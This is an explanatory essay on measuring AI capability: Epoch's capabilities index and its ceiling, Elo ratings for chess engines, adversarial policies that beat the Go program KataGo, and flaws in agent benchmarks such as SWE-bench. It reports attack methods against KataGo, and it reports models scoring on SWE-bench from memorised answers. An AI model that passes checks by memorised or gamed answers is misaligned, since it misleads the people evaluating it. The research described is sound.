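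With this link, a tester can compare models that each took only one of the tests. Llama 2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, scored 17% on GSM8K, which puts it 1.6 logits below that test's difficulty. GPT-5 scored 91% on the contest, which puts it 2.3 logits above the contest's difficulty and, through the link, 7.2 above GSM8K's. GPT-5 is therefore 8.8 logits ahead of Llama 2-7B.

GPT-5's score of 27% on FrontierMath extends the scale upwards. It puts FrontierMath at 3.3 logits harder than the contest and 8.2 harder than GSM8K. No model in the data has scores on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, so the 8.2 figure depends entirely on the contest as the link between them.

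The estimated gap between GSM8K and the contest depends on which of the five shared models is used. Three give gaps between 4.7 and 5.0 logits, but two versions of GPT-4 give 6.8 and 7.0. Both versions scored only 1% on the contest, and a score of 2% would have reduced the gap by 0.7 logits. Linking the tests reliably requires models that get a fair number of questions right and a fair number wrong on both.

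### One fit for all the benchmarks

The index estimates all the links at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the model behind it:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the Rasch formula with a slope added, except that each "item" is a whole benchmark and the result is a percentage.

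The slope shows how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the ARC-AGI puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Benchmarks that mix easy and hard questions tend to have shallow slopes. They cover a wider range of capability but give noisier results, as *A benchmark is a sensor* explains.

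Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The program does not use release dates, so the steady rise over time in the results was not built in.

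The test scores alone do not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Unlike the IQs they resemble, these numbers do not express a rank in any population.

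In 2026, Epoch replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which uses the same formula but gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) cites better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason for the change.

### The record of November 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 about a week later. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, lists GPT-4 at 122 in March 2023.

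Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That month, OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best models without this ability had gained only 6 points a year. Extending the 14-point trend to 12 November 2026 gives a score of 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 was therefore about five months ahead of the trend, at the upper edge of the interval. The comparison is approximate because Epoch calculated the trend before it changed its method.

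One high score is weak evidence that progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test a method for detecting accelerations. The method usually detected a doubling in speed within two or three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38% of the simulations without an acceleration.

Epoch's 90% intervals for some earlier models, also from the older method, show how precise the index is:

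| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3 to 156.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |

The interval for Fable 5 covers more than five months of progress at the recent rate. An equally wide interval around Fable 5.2's score would run from about 171 to 177.

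Part of the intervals' width comes from the choice of anchors. Epoch sets GPT-5's score to 150, so that score has no interval. Uncertainty grows with distance from the anchors. Models near the top share much of this error, so the difference between two of them can be more certain than it appears from their overlapping intervals.

Scores also change when Epoch updates its data. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 on the index in Epoch's 2025 data and 147 in September 2026, though the model was the same.

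### When the top model nearly maxes out every test

A single saturated benchmark does little harm to the index. GSM8K still helps to place models from 2023, while harder tests separate the newer ones. But scores on the hardest tests are also approaching the maximum. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, and GPT-6 Astra has since reached 98% on the fourth.

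Suppose the index consisted of ten benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. Epoch's method assumes that a score scatters around its expected value s with a standard deviation of 2σ√(s(1 − s)), where σ is the scatter at a score of 50%. Dividing this by the steepness of the curve, αs(1 − s), converts it into index points. For ten independent scores, the error is then approximately

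standard error = 2σ / (α√(10s(1 − s)))

With σ at 0.1, or 10 percentage points, and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes known exactly, the results are as follows.

| True capability | Expected score on each test | Standard error (points) | Estimate if every score is one percentage point too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 1.3 | 149.6 |
| 170 | 88% | 2.0 | 169.1 |
| 190 | 98.2% | 4.8 | 185.5 |
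| 210 | 99.75% | 13 | 193.7 |
| 230 | 99.97% | 35 | 195.6 |

The last column matters most in practice, because combining more tests does not remove an error they all share. Wrong answer keys or an unsuitable harness could easily make a model lose one point in every hundred. This would hardly change the estimate for a model at 150, but the estimates for models at 210 and 230 would be only two points apart.

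Perfect scores cause a further problem. Epoch describes the scatter with a beta distribution, which cannot produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so it replaces anything above 0.999 with 0.999, a choice Tim H (2026) drew attention to in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. In the ten-benchmark example, a model with 100% on every test would get an estimate of about 194. With a limit of 0.99 the estimate would be 186, and with 0.9999 it would be 199. The beta distribution would give a standard error of only about 3 points in all three cases, even though perfect scores set no upper bound on the model's capability.

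Epoch prevents the worst of this by giving a model an index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. In the example, a model reaches 90% at a capability of 172, so anything much stronger would get no index. The available tests therefore impose a ceiling, roughly where a model scores 90% on the fourth-hardest benchmark. Epoch notes that the index has no maximum, which is true of the formula.

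Adding a harder benchmark raises this ceiling, but someone has to write it, and its place on the scale is uncertain at first. If a model with an index of 174 scores 2% on a new benchmark, the benchmark's difficulty could be 193 with a slope of 0.2, or 223 with a slope of 0.08. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them. In the extreme case, every model would get every question right on the old benchmarks and every question wrong on the new ones. The difficulty gap between the two sets could then be any size, and no statistical method could recover it from the scores.

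### One ability or several?

Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity, and they acknowledge that capabilities have more than one dimension. Their formula still predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explains an average of 81% of the variation between models.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the models span several years. Newer models usually have more computing power and better training, so they are better at nearly everything. A single number can explain most of the difference between a model from 2023 and one from 2025 but be a poor guide to which of this month's top models is best at a particular kind of work.

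The errors in the predictions follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted at repairing real software, and several did worse than predicted at working out where photographs were taken. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted at the photograph task. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, whose analysis Ho and colleagues cite, found that two dimensions explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is close to the index, and he called the second "Claudiness", meaning strength in coding and weakness in vision and mathematics.

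Claude models' weakness in mathematics did not last. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, against about 75% for GPT-5.5. A second number would have described the models of 2025 better, but it might not have kept the same meaning for later models.

Models rank differently again on professional work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests agents on 50 tax assignments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra only 4.8%, although Astra held the index record until Fable 5.2 arrived. The exact order is unreliable because there were so few assignments and so many failures, but nothing in the index suggested that Astra would do so poorly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The two models with the highest index scores may still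 be the best of the six, but their scores did not show which jobs they could do.

A single scale works even less well for comparing models with people. By 2025 the best models far outscored skilled non-experts on GPQA's science questions, but GPT-5.5 could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games, which ordinary people can play. A scale that gives models and people one number each would have to rank the same group higher on both tests.

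Epoch also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model can have a mathematics index of 160 and a general one of 155. The separate indexes help users with a particular task in mind, but each draws on fewer benchmarks and can run out of unsaturated ones sooner. Epoch requires scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the field.

### Are ten points always the same?

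Epoch describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, a ten-point rise multiplies the odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI, whatever the model's starting level. But as with any ability scale, an unevenly stretched version with differently shaped curves would fit the scores equally well.

Even if we accept the formula, we need accurate slopes to compare points at different levels. No benchmark measures well at both 105 and 165, so a chain of benchmarks has to link the two levels. If the top benchmarks have a true slope of 0.12 and the fit gives 0.10, a true gap of 10 points between two strong models will appear as 12. The slopes of new benchmarks are hard to estimate for the same reason their difficulties are.

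The claim that progress accelerated with reasoning models depends on the index's units. The earlier trend runs from GPT-4 at 126 to GPT-4.5 at 138, and the later one from o1-mini at 137 to Fable 5 at 162. The acceleration would disappear only if ten points in the upper range represented less than half as much improvement as ten points in the lower range. It would take a very large error in the slopes to produce that difference, but a different choice of scale could easily do so.

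METR's time horizons offer a rough comparison. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150 and Opus 4.6 scored 155, and their horizons were about 5 and 12 hours. GPT-6 Astra scored 14 points above Opus 4.6, which would imply a horizon of about 84 hours, or two working weeks. Its reported horizon is about one week, but errors in both measures could explain the difference.

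Over this range, a ten-point gain has therefore come with very roughly a fourfold increase in task length. METR's logarithmic scale is itself close to a scale in logits, so this pattern does not show that the points represent equal steps in ability. The points also need not be equally useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, expects most users to notice little difference between Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 on everyday tasks, and recommends the stronger model for difficult, complex or long ones. If both models already do someone's work without mistakes, that person gains nothing from a higher index.

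## Chess ratings: ability measured by contests

All the tests discussed so far need someone to write the questions and someone to know the answers, but chess needs neither. The players set each other problems, and the rules determine who has won. Some newer tests have AI models set each other problems in the same way. A tester can therefore compare two chess players even if nobody understands their moves. A computer first beat a reigning world champion in a match in 1997, and the best chess programs, called *engines*, have long been far stronger than any person. If contests have no ceiling, chess ratings should still measure the ability of these engines.

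### The Elo formula

Chess federations use a rating system designed by the Hungarian-American physicist Arpad Elo. It predicts a player's score from the player's rating minus the opponent's:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

| Difference in rating | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% |

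The Elo formula is the Rasch formula with the opponent's rating in place of the item's difficulty. A lead of 400 points makes the odds ten to one, so one logit is about 174 points. The formula does not predict how many games end in draws. A score of 76 points from 100 games could be 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

After each event, the federation adjusts the player's rating. The Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* gives the rule as new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score), where K limits how far one game can move the rating. K is usually 10 for grandmasters.

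### A hundred wins in a row

If one player beats another in all 100 of their games, no finite rating difference fits the result, just as no finite ability fits a perfect exam score. In its rating regulations, the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), calls such a difference "necessarily indeterminate" and records it as 800 points by convention.

The games do set a lower limit on the stronger player's lead. If the lead were only 600 points, the chance of 100 straight wins would be at most about 5%. At 1,200 points the chance could be 90%, and at 3,000 the wins would be practically certain, so the results cannot be used to tell a large lead from an enormous one.

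This problem is easy to miss because the adjustment rule always produces a number. If the players start with equal ratings, K is 10 and the loser's rating stays fixed, the winner is about 285 points ahead after 100 wins and about 695 ahead after 1,000. These figures depend on K and the number of games, and they would be the same for any player who always won.

Intermediate opponents reduce the number of games needed to measure a large rating gap. If one engine is 1,200 points stronger than another, measuring the gap directly with a standard error of 50 points takes about 12,000 games, ignoring draws. With two more engines in between, spaced 400 points apart, about 1,300 games are enough. The range of opponents serves the same purpose as the range of items in an exam, but nobody has to write harder items, because each new champion becomes an opponent for its successors. NextChessMove's *Dev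 Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) describes a site that plays every new version of the engine Stockfish 20,000 times against an old one. The site has replaced Stockfish 14 with Stockfish 15 as the opponent.

On one such ladder, a list kept by a group of volunteers called CCRL, the top rating for an engine on a single processor rose from 2921 in 2006 to 3506 in 2021, according to rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year*. If these ratings are taken literally, the 2021 engine would score about 97% against the 2006 engine.

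### How engines get their ratings

Hobbyists produce most engine ratings on their own computers. In *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist* (Pohl, 2026), Stefan Pohl has 16 engines play 1,000 games against each of the others, 120,000 in all. Each engine gets three minutes per game plus one second per move. A program then finds the ratings that best fit all the results. Since only rating differences affect the predictions, Pohl fixes the scale by setting one engine, Stockfish 17.1, to 3854. The margins of error are 4 points either way.

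The top ratings on four lists from 2026 are:

| List | Month | Top engine | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL Blitz (fast standard chess) | May | Stockfish 17.1 | 3792 |
| Pohl's list | January | Stockfish, development version | 3876 |
| CCRL Chess324 | September | Stockfish 18 | 3829 |
| CCRL Fischer Random | September | Reckless 0.9.0 | 4101 |

CCRL (2026) calculated its blitz ratings from 1.96 million games between 2,782 programs. The last two lists come from *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) and use altered starting positions. Fischer Random shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, and Chess324 does the same but leaves the kings and rooks in place. Stockfish 18 has 4093 points in Fischer Random, 264 more than in Chess324, but each list has its own scale, so the difference does not show that it plays Fischer Random better. In September, Stockfish's developers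 released version 19, which gained up to 44 points on version 18 in their tests. CCRL was only starting to test version 19 when the September lists were published.

### The weak link to human ratings

The highest rating a person has ever held is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014. Stockfish is rated 3792, but the two ratings can't be compared directly because they come from separate groups of players who hardly ever meet. If they were on the same scale, the 910-point gap would mean that Carlsen would be expected to draw about one game in 95. Linking the scales takes games between people and engines, and near the top the people would lose almost all of them. Pohl calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engines no longer have realistic human ratings.

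Engine ratings correspond poorly to human ratings even at levels where people can still compete. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped develop the engine Komodo, compared two engine rating lists, CCRL and CEGT. The lists agreed at around 3500, but at the level of strong amateurs CCRL's ratings were about 200 to 250 points higher. He attributed this to the different programs the lists use to turn results into ratings. In *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating*, he described an engine rated 1009 on CCRL's blitz list. Its download page gave it a rating of 2050 on Lichess, a website where people play online.

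Computer Chess Index (2026) tried to link its engine ratings to Lichess ratings by letting engines play on Lichess. It found that dividing its ratings by 1.82 and adding 987 roughly gives the Lichess rating. A gap of 100 points between two engines on its list would be about 55 points on Lichess. The two scales differ in their unit as well as their starting point, so matching them at one level would not make them agree at another. The project warns that they are not directly comparable.

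A handicap can restore the link because it gives the weaker side a chance. Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, running on an ordinary four-core computer, would be on a par with the human champion if it had a thousandth of his thinking time. They had no match to confirm the estimate, but a match could test it. A handicap also has a plain meaning, unlike a 900-point rating lead.

### When nobody loses

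Draws also limit how well chess can measure ability, and adding more opponents cannot remove this limit. In *Anti Draw Openings*, Pohl reports that Stockfish 15 and KomodoDragon 3.1 drew between 83% and 94% of their games in matches played from four ordinary sets of opening positions. As players improve, they make fewer losing mistakes, so more of their games are drawn, and a draw gives little evidence of which player is better.

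Testers respond by starting games from positions in which White already has a clear advantage. Each engine plays the position once with White and once with Black, so neither benefits overall. The stronger engine wins more often with White or saves more games with Black. For *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, Pohl took the first moves of games between strong human players and sorted the resulting positions by how far ahead an engine judged White to be, measured in pawns. Stockfish 16 then played Torch 1, another leading engine, 1,000 times from each set:

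| Starting positions | Draws | Stockfish's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, first set | 91.6% | 15 |
| Balanced, second set | 91.1% | 24 |
| White ahead by 0.85 to 0.94 pawns | 53.7% | 82 |
| White ahead by 0.95 to 1.04 pawns | 42.6% | 92 |
| White ahead by 1.05 to 1.14 pawns | 32.9% | 67 |

The unbalanced positions widen the gap between the engines' scores, and they also give more evidence per game about which engine is stronger. Scores vary more when there are fewer draws, but the lead grows faster than the error. By the usual formula for the error of an average, a game from the first unbalanced set gives about 2.5 to 5.5 times as much evidence as a balanced one.

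However, the size of the lead now depends on the tester's choice of openings and scoring. The same two engines are 15 or 92 points apart depending on the opening positions. Kaufman (2021), in *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released*, warned that if some testers in a group used unbalanced openings and others didn't, the differences between engines would depend mainly on the mix. Pohl also rates his engines by *game pairs*, in which an engine gets a full win for scoring more than one of the two points available from an opening. Stockfish 17.1 leads the last engine on his list by 187 points when he counts games individually and by 451 when he counts the same games in pairs.

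Unbalanced openings also have a ceiling. If White's advantage is large enough, whichever engine plays White wins, and the pair of games ends 1–1. This happened in 19% of the pairs on Pohl's list. In *UHO Draw Death?*, Kappe feared that such ties would become the norm as engines improved, and that testers would have an ever narrower range of useful positions. Two players who never made a mistake would tie from any opening, with one win each if the position is winning for White and two draws if it is drawn.

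### What rating would perfect play have?

Chess is a finite game, so every position has a definite result if both sides play perfectly. Nobody has proved the result for the starting position, but most experts believe it is a draw. *Endgame tablebases* give the result for positions with few pieces. A computer builds them by working backwards from every checkmate and storing the result of each position. Complete tables for up to seven pieces have existed since 2012. They provide an answer key without errors, even for endings that no grandmaster understands. Pohl's testing program stops each game when five pieces are left and looks up the result. But the starting position has 32 pieces, and the number of positions grows too fast with each added piece for anyone to extend the tables that far.

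If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, even bad players have some chance of drawing against a perfect one. Suppose a program chooses each move at random from 35 legal moves, only one of which holds the draw, and the game lasts 40 moves. The program draws about once in 10^62 games, which by Elo's formula puts the perfect player about 24,800 points ahead. This limit on the perfect player's lead is finite but absurdly high, and a much lower one requires an assumption about how well today's engines would do against perfect play.

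Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, makes such an assumption in his University at Buffalo lecture notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025). He considers it plausible that Stockfish 17, with plenty of time and a little randomness in its choice of moves, could score at least 25% against every possible opponent, the equivalent of drawing half its games and losing the rest. That score corresponds to a deficit of 191 points, so no opponent could be more than about 200 points stronger. Regan puts the limit in the 3800s and treats 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range. On Pohl's list, where Stockfish 17.1 has 3854, the same argument would put the limit near 4045.

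The developers report that Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17, and that version 19 gained up to 44 more. Together, these gains would equal almost half of Regan's 191 points. But these gains probably overstate how much closer the engine is to perfect play, because the project's testing system uses unbalanced openings, which widen the rating gaps between versions.

Regan also tried to estimate the rating of perfect play by extrapolation. He plotted how often players of different ratings choose the move an engine prefers and extended the line to 100%, which gave a rating above 5000. But strong engines agree with one another only about 75% of the time, and at 75% the line gives a rating within his range. When he used the average size of players' errors instead, one straight line reached zero error at 3193, well below the ratings of existing engines. Part of the problem is that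 the engine that judged the moves played at only about 3100 to 3200 in the mode he used, so its judgements are unreliable for stronger players. Regan warns against taking the estimates above 3100 at face value.

Other estimates have less support. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues that a sufficiently strong player can always steer towards a draw, and puts the limit at around 4000 without a calculation. One of his readers had extrapolated the rise in draws between engines to the point where every game is drawn, and got 3700 to 3800. All these figures refer to scales that can differ by hundreds of points, so their closeness is only weak evidence for a limit in that range.

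Perfect play may not have a single rating. Two players could both avoid every losing mistake, while one set difficult traps and the other aimed for the simplest draw. They would always draw with each other, but the first would win more games against weaker opponents and so have a higher rating.

### The Go program that amateurs could outdo

A rating also does not establish whether a player who wins has the ability that winning normally shows. The clearest evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a Go program, is much stronger than any professional. Shin Jinseo, the world's best human player, beat it 2–1 in a 2026 match, but he received two extra stones at the start and a time advantage, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

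Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, beat KataGo without any handicap. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo by playing against it repeatedly. Their first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, which worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. After blocking this trick, they trained an adversary that lets KataGo form a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounds the ring, which KataGo does not defend until it is too late. This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, it lost 72% of the time.

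The adversary is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. Its 97% score against KataGo would put it about 600 Elo points above KataGo, which is far above the amateurs, who are above the adversary. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because Elo's formula assumes that such circles do not occur. A tester who had seen only the games against KataGo would have called the adversary the strongest Go player in the world.

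KataGo's own rating was misleading in another way. The rating was based on games against people and similar programs, and it was a good guide to how KataGo would do against them in future. But those opponents had hardly ever tested whether KataGo could defend ring-shaped groups, which a beginner can learn to do. Human experts learned how to attack these groups by studying the adversary's games, and then beat KataGo and other top programs without a computer's help. A ladder of opponents therefore needs to include different styles of play as well as different strengths, just as an exam should cover more than one topic.

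The result also weakens Regan's argument about chess, which requires a good score against every possible opponent. KataGo would have seemed likely to meet that standard until someone trained an opponent specifically to beat it. Chess engines may be harder to exploit in this way, but their high scores against one another cannot establish this.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already tried the first, adding positions from the attack to the program's training. The improved KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary, but further training produced new adversaries. One won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another won 91% of games against the December 2023 version with an unrelated attack that gets KataGo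 to give away two stones for no reason, though this worked less well when KataGo searched more.

For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the adversaries it had trained against. *Iterated adversarial training* reports that a new adversary still won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. The last adversary from the nine rounds won 42% even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

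The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design first used for images. The ring attack worked on this program too. *Vision transformer* lists five other strong Go programs with the same weakness, all of which used the older type of network. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program trains by playing against itself and so rarely meets a strategy it would not choose. KataGo's developer, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, points out that ring fights come in an enormous number of forms. The defender has to handle all of them, because an adversary needs to find only one that works.

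Tseng and colleagues also measured how much computing it takes to train an opponent that wins. The adversary that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the KataGo it beat, and the one that won 42% against deep search needed 26%. Ratings don't measure this. A program could hold the same rating for years while the computing needed to defeat it rose sharply, or gain hundreds of points while that amount stayed just as low.

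## Scoring above the pass mark

Most benchmarks for AI agents score work only as pass or fail, so a barely adequate solution earns as much as an excellent one. When a benchmark no longer distinguishes the top agents, developers usually move to a harder one. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored the published runs of eight agent benchmarks to find out whether the tasks or the scoring prevented them from distinguishing the top agents.

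They concluded that much of the problem came from the scoring. A single pass or fail per task provides too little information to separate agents of nearly equal ability, and it gives no credit for beating the *reference*, the known solution or human result that sets the pass mark.

Three of the eight benchmarks matter most here. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems reported in open-source Python software. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The patch succeeds if it passes the tests for that problem and doesn't cause any of the project's other tests to fail. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench, which has 89 hand-made tasks, such as configuring systems and training models, that an agent carries out by typing commands.

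The third, *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025), is built from 40 past programming contests on the Japanese site AtCoder. In one contest, the program has to choose 50 of 1,000 food deliveries and plan the shortest possible route for them. Nobody knows the best answer, so contestants compete to find a shorter route than anyone else.

### Ties at the top

In September 2026, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified were within 3.6 percentage points of one another. Dong and colleagues sorted agents into *tiers* by going down the ranking and starting a new tier whenever an agent did significantly worse than the current tier's leader. All ten ended up in one tier. Two years earlier, the top ten had spanned 19.2 points and three tiers.

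The leading agents mostly solve the same problems. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found that the top ten all solved 285 of the 500 and all failed another 51, which leaves 164 that can help to separate them. Suppose that one agent alone solves b problems and its neighbour in the ranking alone solves c. Their difference is significant at the usual level when

|b − c| ≥ 1.96 × √(b + c)

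Neighbours in the top thirty typically get different results on 61 problems, so one would need to lead by more than 15 problems for the gap to be statistically significant, but the typical lead is one problem.

Adding more problems of the same kind would hardly help. Liu and colleagues estimate that it would take about 26,000 problems to separate a typical pair of neighbours at the top of the ranking. They also tried dropping every problem that the top twenty all solved or all failed. This widened the spread of the top thirty's scores from 8.8 points to 18.7, but no neighbouring pair became distinguishable, because those problems had never counted in the comparison.

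### Errors in the tests

The tests used to grade the patches also give some wrong results. Developers wrote them to check one particular repair, so the tests can miss faults in other solutions. One task in Django, a toolkit for building websites, requires the program to convert a password to text before passing it to the database software. The original test uses only passwords that are already text, so 25 patches passed without the conversion.

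Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, had a language model write plausible but wrong patches and then write new tests to catch those that passed. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches from the top thirty agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

Dong and colleagues found that the stronger tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches. At that rate, an agent scoring 78% would lose about 14 points, roughly four times the gap between first and tenth place. Most of this loss is common to all the agents and does not affect their order. But the rejection rate also varies between agents by about 2 points more than chance would explain, and neighbours in the ranking typically score only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

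Stronger tests still did not reveal the agents' true order. They cut the top tier from 23 of the 30 agents to 5, which helps identify a leading group. They also reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been exactly tied, but removing the same share of each agent's passes at random reversed about as many. The stronger tests may also reject some correct patches, which Dong and colleagues could examine only by simulation.

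OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had compiled in 2024, for two reasons, one of which was that some tests reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one case the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but the problem description doesn't include that name, so a correct patch that uses another name fails.

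These 82 or so flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark. An agent that failed them all and solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen the answers in training. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the Django version that had introduced it. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark instead of better programming.

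Some of the top ten's solutions may have come from memory, which weakens one of Dong and colleagues' arguments. They point out that the top ten together solve 91% of the problems, and infer that the benchmark has not reached its ceiling.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. One task specified a single space where the hidden test expected two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Yu and colleagues had already found that the tests in a sample from SWE-bench Pro needed strengthening about as often as those in the easier benchmark.

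### No credit above the reference

ALE-Bench avoids many of these errors because it scores the result a program achieves, such as the length of a route. Its official scale, called *performance*, converts the program's rank among the human contestants into a number like an Elo rating. On this scale, the top ten of 145 models form three tiers.

Dong and colleagues then graded the same runs as pass or fail, with the median human contestant as the pass mark. Five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten merged into one tier. Adding partial credit for runs below the median did not separate them, but adding credit for the margin above it restored all three tiers. Pass/fail scoring had discarded this margin for the 47.8% of runs that beat the median human. With only 40 problems, the third tier is uncertain, but graded scoring gave at least two tiers in 99.6% of random resamples of the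 problems.

A Stanford University database applies an even lower pass mark, recording only whether the judging program accepted each solution. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ALE-Bench* lists leading models with scores of 1.0 and 0.995.

The official performance scale has a ceiling because it depends only on rank, and no rank is higher than first. Contest scores, however, can keep rising after AI systems surpass the best people, as Imajuku and colleagues argue. Sakana AI has already reported an agent that finished ahead of 804 people in a live AtCoder contest. In July 2026, an OpenAI system beat every human finalist in AtCoder's world final. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the previous year's winner guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its result, a margin that a score based on rank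 would not reflect.

### Raising the pass mark

Researchers can also use ALE-Bench to test the usual remedy, a higher pass mark, on the same tasks. Dong and colleagues compared 46 models released by the end of 2025 with 95 released later.

| Scoring rule | Tiers in earlier top ten | Tiers in later top ten | Earlier models with zero on every task | Later models with zero on every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
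| Pass mark at the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Pass mark at the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% | 73% |
| Pass mark chosen to separate the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Six pass marks per task | 2 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Graded score, clipped at 3 | 2 | 3 | 0% | 0% |

Requiring models to match the contest winner separates the ten best later models, but it gives 89% of the earlier models zero on every task. The pass mark that suits the earlier models leaves the later ones tied. A task with a single pass mark is like an exam item with a single difficulty, and raising the mark shifts the range of ability it can measure but doesn't widen it.

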